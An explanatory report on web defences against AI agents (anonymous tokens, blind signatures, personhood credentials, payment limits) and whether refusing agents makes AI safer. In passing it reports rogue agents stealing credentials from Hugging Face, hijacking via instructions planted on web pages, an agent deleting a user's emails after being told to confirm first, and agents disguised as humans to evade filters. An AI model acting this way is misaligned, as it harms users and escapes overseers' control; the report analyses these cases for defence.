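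Shorter lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential is useful. The maximum lifetime of a new website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. The non-profit authority Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days. A six-day limit would have made the false Google certificate expire before August, though an intruder who still controlled the authority could have issued another. The limit would not have helped with eMudhra's keys, because an attacker could have used them to sign new certificates at will.

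The Drift thieves also had refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Short-lived access tokens are little protection against someone who can keep renewing them. Tying each token to a private key, as the Personal Agent Protocol does, would help more, provided the operator stores the key separately from the tokens.

Short-lived passes also make outages worse. An agent whose pass lasts a day can usually work through a three-hour failure of the authority that issues it, but an agent whose pass lasts ten minutes will stop within ten minutes. Microsoft's experience suggests that operators should automate key replacement and practise it, since a company that fears replacing its keys may stop doing so.

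Limits on what each authority may vouch for could reduce the damage most, but the web has used them sparingly. Website owners can publish a record that names the authorities allowed to issue their certificates. Honest authorities check this record, but an intruder who controls an authority can ignore it. Browsers can enforce stricter limits. After an Indian government authority issued false Google certificates in 2014, Chrome restricted the root certificate behind it to a short list of Indian domains. Such limits don't suit commercial authorities, which want to sell certificates to anyone.

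Limits on what each authority can vouch for may be easier to introduce for agents, because the lists of trusted authorities are still new. A library association that vouches for archive crawlers has no need to vouch for agents that spend money, and a shop could refuse any order from an agent that only the association had vouched for. The shop's software would have to enforce that rule every time. Microsoft's 2016 key had a similar limit, but the State Department's mail system accepted the key anyway.

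## Can an agent or a person be trusted without being identified?

An agent or a person can be trusted for many purposes without being identified. To stop one visitor from copying ten million pages, a website has to limit what each visitor does, but it doesn't need to know anyone's name. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on ways for a visitor to prove that she is in good standing, perhaps because she passed a CAPTCHA or pays for an account somewhere, without revealing who she is or letting websites link her visits.

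Agents make the loss of privacy more serious. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why we want to identify agents and how doing so affects the people they act for. If a customer's agent shows the same identity to a pharmacy and a newspaper, the two can work out which medicines she takes and what she reads.

### How an anonymous token works

An anonymous token is a cryptographic proof that its holder passed a check, and nobody can link it to the holder's identity. The best-known system, Privacy Pass, began as a way to spare Tor users constant CAPTCHAs. Tor hides people's network addresses by sending their traffic through other computers, so many users appear to a website under the same address, and the website tends to distrust them all. The IETF published the current version of Privacy Pass in June 2024 as RFCs 9576 to 9578.

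Suppose a customer visits a shop that uses the system. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe the exchange roughly as follows:

1. The shop asks her browser for a token from an issuer that the shop trusts.
2. An attester checks something about her, such as whether she can solve a CAPTCHA or has a valid account.
3. Her browser picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs it without seeing the original.
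4. The browser removes the disguise. The random number and its signature now form the token.
5. The shop checks the signature, and also checks that nobody has already spent this token.

The shop learns from the token only that the visitor passed a check the shop trusts. Even if the shop, the attester and the issuer compare their records, they can't use the token to identify the customer.

### A blind signature with small numbers

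The third step uses a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced. It lets someone sign a document without seeing it, much like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the document inside.

The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a public number N. The issuer also publishes a number e and keeps a number d secret. It chooses them so that raising any number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number. The browser picks a message m and a random blinding factor r, and then:

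Blinded message: b = m × rᵉ

Issuer's reply: t = bᵈ = mᵈ × r

Signature: s = t ÷ r = mᵈ

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that sᵉ = m.

In this example, N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message is 5, and the blinding factor is 2. The browser works out 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and sends 7 to the issuer. The issuer works out 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 33, and returns 28. The browser divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. The shop works out 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. This matches the message, so the signature is valid.

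The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the shop saw 5 and 14. Sharing these numbers doesn't help them link the two pairs, because the 7 could also have come from the message 14 with the blinding factor 8.

With numbers this small, anyone could see that 33 is 3 × 11 and work out the secret d. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues) specifies 2,048-bit keys, which have about 617 digits. Real systems also hash the message, which means scrambling it with a function that nobody can practically reverse. Without hashing, a forger could pick 2 as a signature, cube it, and claim that the issuer had signed the message 8.

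Any website can check these tokens with the issuer's public key, so it can accept them without the issuer's permission. In a second version, only the issuer can check them. Neither version hides the customer's network address. An issuer could also recognise each person's tokens by secretly using a different key for each person, so Davidson and colleagues recommend that browsers make sure they all get the same key.

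### Giving each visitor an allowance

A basic token shows only whether it is valid, according to the IETF's *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026). A website can't easily give a well-behaved visitor more access or cancel a token that the issuer has already handed out. Anonymous Credit Tokens deal with this by putting a balance in the credential.

Say a shop gives a customer a digital credential worth 100 credits. To open a page, her browser proves that the balance is at least 1, without revealing the balance itself, and spends the credential. The shop returns a new one worth 99 credits, or fewer if she has behaved suspiciously. When she comes back, the shop can't tell that this is the credential it gave her. Each credential has a serial number that the browser reveals only when spending it, so she can't use the same one twice.

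Mozilla (2026) describes PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), a larger design that would use such credentials across the web. TechSpot reports that Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are also working on it. A site that already knows the customer, such as a VPN company she pays, acts as an "Anchor" and gives her anonymous endorsements. Another site's "Moderator", usually the site itself, accepts an endorsement and gives her a credential with an allowance. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one.

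Her agent could carry her credentials and draw on her allowance, so she would lose access if it misbehaved. The man who runs an open model at home would no longer need Cloudflare's approval or 300 clean visits to each shop. A company that runs agents could also become an Anchor and vouch for them. Either way, a thousand copies of a rogue agent with one stolen credential would share one allowance.

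Mozilla's examples of scarce resources include phone numbers and email addresses as well as paid subscriptions, but SIM farms sell phone verifications for cents. Because the Moderator can't tell Anchors apart, it has to limit every newcomer to the access it would give users of its weakest Anchor. If nine Anchors require a paid subscription and the tenth accepts a cheap phone number, attackers will use the tenth. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports of which Anchor they used. Separate servers would combine these reports to show which Anchors most of the abusers come from, without revealing which one any individual used.

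sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises the underlying difficulty as a choice of two out of three: a system of rate limits can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable. PACT aims for anonymity and accountability, which puts pressure on decentralisation. Mozilla acknowledges that cautious websites might trust only a few Anchors, which would then become gatekeepers. It still prefers this to Apple's Private Access Tokens, which since 2022 have vouched for people using Apple's devices and therefore favour those who buy approved hardware.

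PACT was not in use by the end of July 2026 (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*). Mozilla says the whole design still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

### What Cloudflare proposed in November

In its 5 November post, *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, Cloudflare considered the problem from the website's side. An agent that runs on a company's servers stands between the customer and the shop, much as a VPN does. Shops could once block VPNs and ask visitors to switch them off, but according to Rijo, Cloudflare argues that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents. Cloudflare therefore wants the customer's relationship with the shop, and everyone's security duties, to stay the same whether or not the customer uses an agent.

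Cloudflare's tool for blocking a single account behind a shared agent relies on a Hashed User ID, a code that stands in for the account. The code hides the account name but has to stay the same from one visit to the next, which lets the shop link those visits. A customer who has logged in loses little privacy, since the shop already knows who she is. Someone who only wants to read pages would be better off with anonymous credentials, which Cloudflare had promoted in October 2025 as a way to block a malicious user without tracking anybody.

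### Proving that someone is a person

Allowances work only if one person can't collect thousands of them. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed that an issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential. The person could use it under a different pseudonym at each website, so that neither the issuer nor the websites could trace her. Adler and colleagues assumed that an AI system could imitate people online but couldn't turn up at an office in person.

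World ID is the largest attempt at something like this. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and turns the pattern of the irises into a code. Software compares the code with those of people already registered and rejects anyone whose code matches. The person's phone then stores a secret key and can prove to a website that this key is on the list of verified people without showing which key it is. The phone also produces one fixed pseudonym for each website.

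World had verified about 18 million people by spring 2026, roughly 0.2% of humanity, so a shop that required World ID would turn away nearly everyone. Authorities in many countries have also intervened. Spain ordered the company to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Hong Kong did the same that May. In 2025 Brazil barred it from paying people for scans, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there, and Thailand ordered it to delete about 1.2 million people's scans.

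Some of these disputes are about things the company could fix, such as whether people who accept payment have freely consented. Deletion is harder, because the system has to keep some data about everyone who has registered to stop them from registering twice. If it deletes all of a person's data at her request, she can register again and get a second identity.

Governments can check for duplicates against records they already hold. An EU regulation of 2024 requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet lets people prove one fact, such as being over 18, without showing the rest of their identity card. But it gives weaker privacy than a blind signature, because it can present ordinary signatures that the issuer would recognise if a website passed them on.

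*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes Estonia's plan, announced in June, to extend the country's existing system of identity and delegated authority to agents acting for users, without giving the agents rights of their own. This would be useful for filing a tax return, where the tax office has to know whose return it is, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to browse anonymously.

### How one person could vouch for five agents

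A credential for one person can also cover a limited number of agents. Jan Camenisch, Susan Hohenberger and colleagues worked out suitable cryptography in *How to Win the Clonewars* (2006), for people who are allowed to use a service a fixed number of times per period. In a simplified version, the customer's phone gives each agent a tag:

tag = F(k, site, month, i), where i is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

Here k is her secret key, F is a scrambling function and i is the agent's slot. The agent also carries a proof that a verified person's key produced the tag and that the slot is between 1 and 5. The website can't link the tags for slots 1 and 2 to the same customer. If she sends a sixth agent, it has to reuse a slot, so the website detects a repeated tag.

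A concert ticket seller could use this against touts. If it allows four tickets per tag and five tags per person, a tout who wants 400 tickets needs 20 people's credentials, or 100 people's if it allows only one tag per person. The idea is no longer purely theoretical, since World released a toolkit in March 2026 that lets people attach proof of their World ID to agents.

### Selling, theft and forced registration

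The tout's next step is to buy credentials. News reports in 2023 described buyers in China getting World credentials for $30 or less from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. At $30 each, 100 credentials would cost $3,000, or $7.50 for each of the 400 tickets, which a tout can easily recover on a popular concert. He could then use them for the next concert, and at other websites even if one site bans them, because the privacy that protects honest users also prevents a ban from following a person to another site.

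Renting out a credential carries a risk that solving CAPTCHAs for money does not. If the ticket seller bans the tag, the person who rented it out can't buy tickets there either, though that may not worry somebody who needs the $30 and never goes to concerts.

A theft victim would have the same problem, though she wouldn't have received the $30. Malware on her phone could copy her key, and any website that banned the thief would also ban her. The issuer could let her replace the key, but then a dishonest person could sell a key, report it stolen and sell the replacement. Limiting replacements to one a year would slow sellers down, but it would lock out the few victims who needed a second replacement within the year, possibly for months.

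The cryptography also cannot detect coercion. An abusive partner could make someone register and hand over the phone. A fresh face check for each use would make selling and coercion harder, but the customer would have to be there every time, so she could not leave the agent to work while she sleeps.

Websites also have to trust the issuer. A government that issues credentials could invent 100,000 citizens to spread propaganda, and websites would accept them all as real people. Accepting credentials from several issuers makes websites less dependent on any one of them, but someone who gets a credential from each of ten issuers can appear as ten people. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one of the checks behind an issuer's tokens fails, websites can no longer trust any of that issuer's tokens, including those of honest people who passed a different check.

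The World Bank estimates that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so a credential based on passports would exclude them. Iris scans don't require documents, but they require a working eye and access to an Orb. Davidson and colleagues recommend accepting many kinds of check so that more people can get tokens, but admit that this makes each token less valuable. That tradeoff seems acceptable for access to ordinary web pages, but not for a bank transfer.

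Even a perfect personhood credential shows only that an agent has a real person behind it, not that the person can control it. Summer Yue, for example, couldn't make her OpenClaw agent stop when it was deleting her emails. But if a site limits each person to four tickets, a disobedient or hijacked agent still can't buy more than four.

### Charging everyone instead

A website could avoid identifying visitors by requiring proof of work, where the visitor's computer has to solve a puzzle that takes a few seconds of calculation for each visit. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton, 2004) examined this method as a defence against spam and found that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many legitimate senders, partly because spammers could use hijacked computers to solve it.

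Suppose a computer must spend 20 seconds solving a puzzle for each email it sends. A spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers can still send 43 million messages a day, while a charity with one computer needs more than 11 days to send a newsletter to 50,000 subscribers. Some open-source projects now use puzzles against AI crawlers with more success, because a crawler may request millions of pages and a reader only a few. A puzzle would add little to the cost of running a shopping agent, since its AI model costs far more to run.

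Micropayments charge money instead of computing time, so the site at least earns something. People dislike deciding whether a page is worth a cent, but agents can readily make hundreds of small transactions (Fortune, 2026). On 4 August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents buy content through x402. Cloudflare (2026) says the wallets will work within safety limits and can give the agent a verifiable identity. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, adds that this identity is optional. Even without it, an agent can be tracked, because most stablecoin payments appear on a public ledger, where anyone can link purchases from the same wallet. Chaum originally proposed blind signatures to prevent such tracking. They let a bank sign digital coins that it can't later trace.

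A refundable deposit is much cheaper for honest visitors. If a site holds $10 for a month and the visitor could have earned 4% a year on it, the deposit costs her about 3 cents, while an abuser loses the whole $10. But a site that keeps forfeited deposits gains when it decides that a visitor broke the rules, and an anonymous visitor would find it hard to dispute that decision. An independent organisation should therefore hold the deposits.

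The next table compares these charges with an anonymous credential for a fraudster who needs to open only ten pages. The limits and prices are invented.

| | Customer reading 100 pages | Scraper copying 10 million pages in a day | Fraudster trying to steal $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second puzzle per page | About 3 minutes of computing | 232 computers working all day | 20 seconds of computing |
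| 1 cent per page | $1 | $100,000 | 10 cents |
| $10 deposit for every 1,000 pages a day | $10, refunded | $100,000, lost if caught | $10, lost if caught |
| Credential for 1,000 pages a day | No charge | 10,000 credentials | One credential |

All four make bulk copying harder, though a scraper with a botnet could still solve the puzzles. None would deter fraudsters, who need so few pages that any requirement demanding enough to stop them would drive away customers first.

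### Reading a page, opening an account, moving money

Anonymous credentials with an allowance are the best fit for reading pages. The website's operator mainly has to prevent bulk copying and overload, and has no good reason to know who is reading. The site should accept endorsements from many sources, and offer a small payment or a puzzle to visitors who have none. An agent can draw on its user's allowance, so the site doesn't have to work out whether the reader is a person or a program.

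Opening an account calls for something harder to obtain in quantity, because one person with a thousand accounts can manipulate reviews or evade bans. A personhood credential with a separate pseudonym for each site would let a forum permanently ban a troublemaker without learning their name. But a forum that required World ID in 2026 would mostly exclude people who had never had access to an Orb. Until more people have such credentials, a refundable deposit or a low limit on new accounts is more realistic.

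Moving money is different because a single bad action can do serious harm, and the law requires banks to know their customers. An agent should prove whose account it is using and what the account holder has allowed it to do. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents' purchases need cryptographic proof of a human's authorisation and its limits. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026) advises businesses to add their own spending caps, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo mistakes. These safeguards also cover agents that don't declare themselves, since they apply to every payment, whether a person or an agent makes it.

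The customer can still keep some privacy from the shop, which needs to know that the payment is good and where to send the washing machine, but not what else her agent has bought that week.

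## Would hostility to agents slow delegation, and would that make AI safer?

Hostility to agents would probably slow the delegation of purchases and payments, but it would do little to slow the growing delegation of coding and office work. Slower delegation would make AI somewhat safer, mainly by keeping mistakes small and giving banks and lawmakers time to prepare. Shops and banks could get most of that benefit by limiting what agents can spend and requiring approval for payments, without refusing agents altogether. Neither approach affects the agents that AI companies use to build their next models.

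### Are people delegating less?

People took up agents quickly in 2026, even as more websites refused them. OpenAI's two main agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, passed 10 million weekly users in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) reported that they had more than 35 million by late September. News of the Hugging Face break-in came out around the time of the July figure and evidently didn't deter many people.

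But these users would hardly notice if a shop refused their agents. Codex mostly writes software, and ChatGPT Work makes files such as spreadsheets and documents, often from the user's own files. Many of the refusals also became known only in October, too late to affect the September figure.

Ordinary consumers still delegate very little to AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and university researchers, found that fewer than 1% of consumers who had recently used ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, compared with about 17% of users at outside organisations (reported in Axios, *AI agents are here for real this time*, June 2026). The number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Inside OpenAI, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that staff generated with the two products, but they get the tool free, with training and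 encouragement. If that explains most of the gap between staff and consumers, cost and unfamiliarity hold back delegation far more than websites do.

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, is closer to the agents that shops refuse, because its tasks included buying groceries. It peaked at four million weekly paying users and fell below one million within months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. Palazzolo and Muppidi report in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?* that OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. Many people didn't know what the product was for, or that it existed, and it had problems with speed, reliability and security. The reported reasons don't include blocks by websites, although users whose agent kept failing may not have known that a website had blocked it.

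### What people say they would hand over

Surveys of trust in agents give very different results depending on the question. The marketing agency Croud found that 69% of Americans were open to AI buying things for them (MediaPost, *Study*, 2026). The consulting firm Accenture found that only one consumer in ten trusted agents to complete a transaction without approval (Hale, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, 2026). Both findings could be right, since a person may be happy for an agent to buy a washing machine if it asks first. In Europe, research found that people were comfortable with advice from AI but mostly not ready to give an agent control of their money (described in Sandle, *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, 2026).

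The companies behind some of these surveys advise businesses on marketing or AI, so they have an interest in the subject. Accenture's survey also reported that 74% of people trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, which is a reason not to take any of the percentages too literally. People use technology they have doubts about. Pew Research Center data in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* show that the share of American adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, even though few expected AI to do society much good.

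Still, if nine in ten people don't want an agent to pay without asking, a bank that requires customers to approve an agent's payments takes away little that most of them want. Banning all agents would also take away the comparisons and advice that many customers want.

Shops have their own reason to be careful, because they may lose a customer over a mistake by an agent they didn't choose. MediaPost's *Horizon* (2026) reports a survey by the media agency Horizon, which found that a bad experience with an automated purchase can damage a customer's loyalty to the brand.

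### What happens after a block?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many tasks people abandon when a website blocks their agent. Researchers who test agents don't all record blocks in the same way. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) examines a common test of web agents on real sites, some of which, including Amazon's, intermittently present CAPTCHAs or deny access. Some evaluations count these blocks as failures by the agent and others don't mention them, but neither method measures what a customer would have done next.

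Retailers can't fill the gap because, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026), they can't yet connect agents' visits to sales. If a shop blocks an agent shopping for a kettle and the agent's user later buys it manually, the shop may record a blocked bot and a sale without linking them.

When a business blocks an agent from doing a task, the customer can respond in three ways. She may do the task herself, which reduces delegation. She may switch to a connection the business approves, such as Muse's agreement with Walmart or a bank's view-only link, which usually narrows what she can delegate. Or she may let the agent use her own browser and password without telling anyone.

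Suppose 100 of a bank's customers use agents to move money, and the bank bans those agents. Fifty customers go back to moving money themselves, 30 switch to the view-only link, and 20 keep using their agents to move money but hide them. The bank can no longer tell which payments come from agents. Because it sees no agents making payments, it could easily conclude that the ban had worked completely.

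A customer can also let an AI make a decision and then carry it out herself. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. If someone buys whatever pension her assistant recommends, a ban on agents at the pension company's website barely changes who made the choice.

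### How slower delegation could help

No study has measured whether slower delegation makes AI safer, so the arguments on both sides rest mostly on reasoning.

Rogue agents would probably earn less if fewer businesses dealt with agents, and the self-sustaining agents that Qu and colleagues hypothesize have to earn enough to cover their running costs. Rogue agents would also find fewer agents to hijack. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page gains nothing when a customer reads the page herself, and little when her agent has no access to her bank. Restricting agents in these ways would help much less against those that steal credentials, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

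Bank of America's principle that a human should approve money leaving an account could also apply to other actions that are hard to reverse, such as signing a contract or deleting records. People seem to keep much of the control even when they delegate heavily. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent. In those sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. But programmers can test the result and undo a bad change, whereas a customer can't test a bank transfer before sending it.

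Slower adoption would also limit the damage from a single fault. If an update makes a shopping agent order two of everything, and each unwanted item costs $30, the fault costs $300,000 when 10,000 people each buy one item through the agent that day. With 10 million people it costs $300 million, even though the company might fix it within hours in both cases.

Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, so that society and safety research can keep up, according to The Decoder. That argument is about building models, but part of it also applies to delegating tasks to them. Lawmakers, for instance, would do better to settle who pays for an agent's mistakes before most households have an agent with access to their savings. Slower delegation would help only if lawmakers, banks and others used the time to prepare.

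### How hostility could backfire

When websites refuse agents, operators have a reason to disguise them as people. Fayolle and colleagues found that a few agents got past every defence they tested, but that agents advertised as hard to detect were not necessarily harder to detect than others and were sometimes easier. Customers will tend to switch to the few that get through, so a website's filter may get worse at detecting agents over time even if most disguises fail.

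Tenner complained to Schneier that websites treated it no better for admitting it was an AI. AI companies could likewise gain nothing from disclosing incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and it disclosed six at the start, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. If a bank responded by banning OpenAI's agents and admitting those of a competitor that publishes nothing, it would give the competitor a good reason to keep quiet. The competitor may have had 60 such incidents. A bank would do better to ask every operator for such reports and judge how each one responds.

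Blocks can also hinder people who investigate rogue agents. Wiedermann-Möller, for example, used his own AI agent to find rogue agents' posts. If websites had admitted only a few companies' shopping agents, his agent might have been unable to open the pages, while the posts stayed up. A business under attack can run its own agents on its own systems whatever other websites do, so this problem mostly affects outside researchers.

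The most serious objection is that delegation moves to places where nobody is watching, as some money transfers did after de-risking. A ban could still do more good than harm. If 20 of the bank's 100 customers hide their agents and the other 80 stop letting agents make payments, total losses rise only if each hidden agent causes more than five times as much loss as before. If 50 hide their agents and the other 50 stop, total losses rise only if each hidden agent causes more than twice as much.

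A hidden agent could well be more dangerous than an agent with limited access. It may have the customer's password, and with it full access to her account, and if it goes wrong, the bank can't block it without locking her out too.

### Delegation inside AI companies

AI companies don't need a shop's permission to delegate work to agents on their own computers. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its products and systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that by September the share was over 90% and code output per engineer had risen 45-fold.

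A 45-fold increase in code doesn't mean research goes 45 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used an earlier figure from Anthropic, an eightfold increase in code by the second quarter. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could get done, if each line of code was as good and concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two estimates may be compatible, because a researcher who finishes her programming in half the time may still have to wait for a large experiment to run. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that by November Anthropic was describing a drastic acceleration as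 imminent.

Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year, and worked with people on more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

This work matters more for safety than shopping does, because an agent that helps to build the next model could pass on its faults. Anthropic warns that rare cases of misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers didn't intend, could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted by The Decoder). METR's research on rogue deployments also focused on agents inside AI companies.

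A website's refusal could still hinder an internal agent that escaped, though only weakly, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from another company's computer. Refusals might also slow AI development by reducing what companies earn from agents, but that effect is probably small too. The Next Web describes OpenAI's effort to sell agents to finance, sales and operations teams, which will mostly use them on their own employers' files.

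Hostility to agents outside AI companies could even make the situation inside them worse. If customers hardly use agents while AI companies use them for nearly everything, the public will see fewer of the small failures that might have warned it about larger ones. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and the companies could prevent it by publishing what goes wrong internally.

### Approvals, limits and delays

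A bank or shop can instead slow down only the actions that could do serious harm. For example, suppose a customer has $10,000 in her account and checks it every five days. A stranger has hijacked her agent and wants all the money. The next table shows how much he could take under different rules, if the bank enforces them, and which benefits of slower delegation each rule keeps.

| Rule | Most the hijacker can take | Safety benefit | What the agent can still do |
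|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $10,000 | None | Everything |
| Refuse all agents | Nothing, or $10,000 if she hides the agent | All of them, unless customers hide their agents | Nothing |
| Read-only access | Nothing directly, though he can see her finances | A person makes every payment | Compare accounts and suggest transfers |
| Approval for every payment | Nothing, unless she approves it | A person decides, if she reads the request | Prepare payments |
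| Limit of $100 a day | About $500 | Mistakes stay small and each theft earns less | Make small purchases without asking |
| Seven-day hold on payments to new recipients | Nothing, if she notices and cancels | A person has time to catch mistakes | Pay familiar bills at once |

Limited access can be safer than a ban. Suppose 100 such customers use agents and the bank blocks all agents, but 20 customers give theirs a password anyway. Those 20 have a total of $200,000 at risk. If the bank instead offered a connection with a $100 daily limit and all 100 used it, they would have about $50,000 at risk. Even if ten kept using passwords, the total would be $145,000. The result depends on how many customers share passwords despite the ban. If only two did, the ban would be safer, with $20,000 at risk, but the other 98 would lose a useful service.

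Each of these rules has a weakness. Approval works only if customers read the requests, and a customer who gets 60 a month will probably stop, so a bank should ask only about payments that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. A seven-day hold doesn't work for purchases that can't wait, such as concert tickets. A daily limit does more to protect each customer than to limit total theft, since a rogue population that had hijacked 1,000 accounts could still collect $100,000 a day. To catch this, banks would have to notice that many small payments were going to the same places.

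It also matters who enforces the rule, because an agent can ignore a limit in its instructions. Summer Yue told her agent to confirm before acting, and it deleted her emails anyway. A limit set by the bank works even if the agent has gone rogue.

This kind of friction can also work inside companies, unlike a website's ban. Employers that use ChatGPT Work can cap its spending, restrict which tools it may use and review its activity. Anthropic goes further with its own research agents by screening every action before it happens. Of more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day, which is a light burden on the work. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through.

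Institutions use their time better if they add friction to particular actions than if they ban agents. A bank that lets agents make $20 payments for a year will learn how often they go wrong and what kinds of dispute follow, which it would have to guess if it refused them.

### What evidence would settle it?

Agent operators could do much to settle whether hostility slows delegation by publishing how often a block ends a task and what the user does next. They have the records, and some would be glad to show how much trade the blocks prevent. To measure hidden use of agents, a bank could anonymously survey a random sample of customers before and after a ban. If nearly everyone went back to making payments themselves, the worry about hidden delegation would look exaggerated.

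Comparing harm is harder because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes wrong when agents can pay without approval, and requiring approval halves that rate. A bank would need about half a million payments under each rule for a good chance of detecting the difference. A large bank could manage this, particularly if it introduced the rule for randomly chosen customers first. It should also count losses among customers whose agents it had refused, since those who hide their agents would otherwise be missing from the results.

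When AI companies delegate work to agents internally, outsiders need to know which harmful actions the companies' screening misses. Independent testers could have agents attempt 1,000 harmful but safely contained actions and count how many the screening stopped. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations with access to the company's internal systems and data, which may make such a test possible there.
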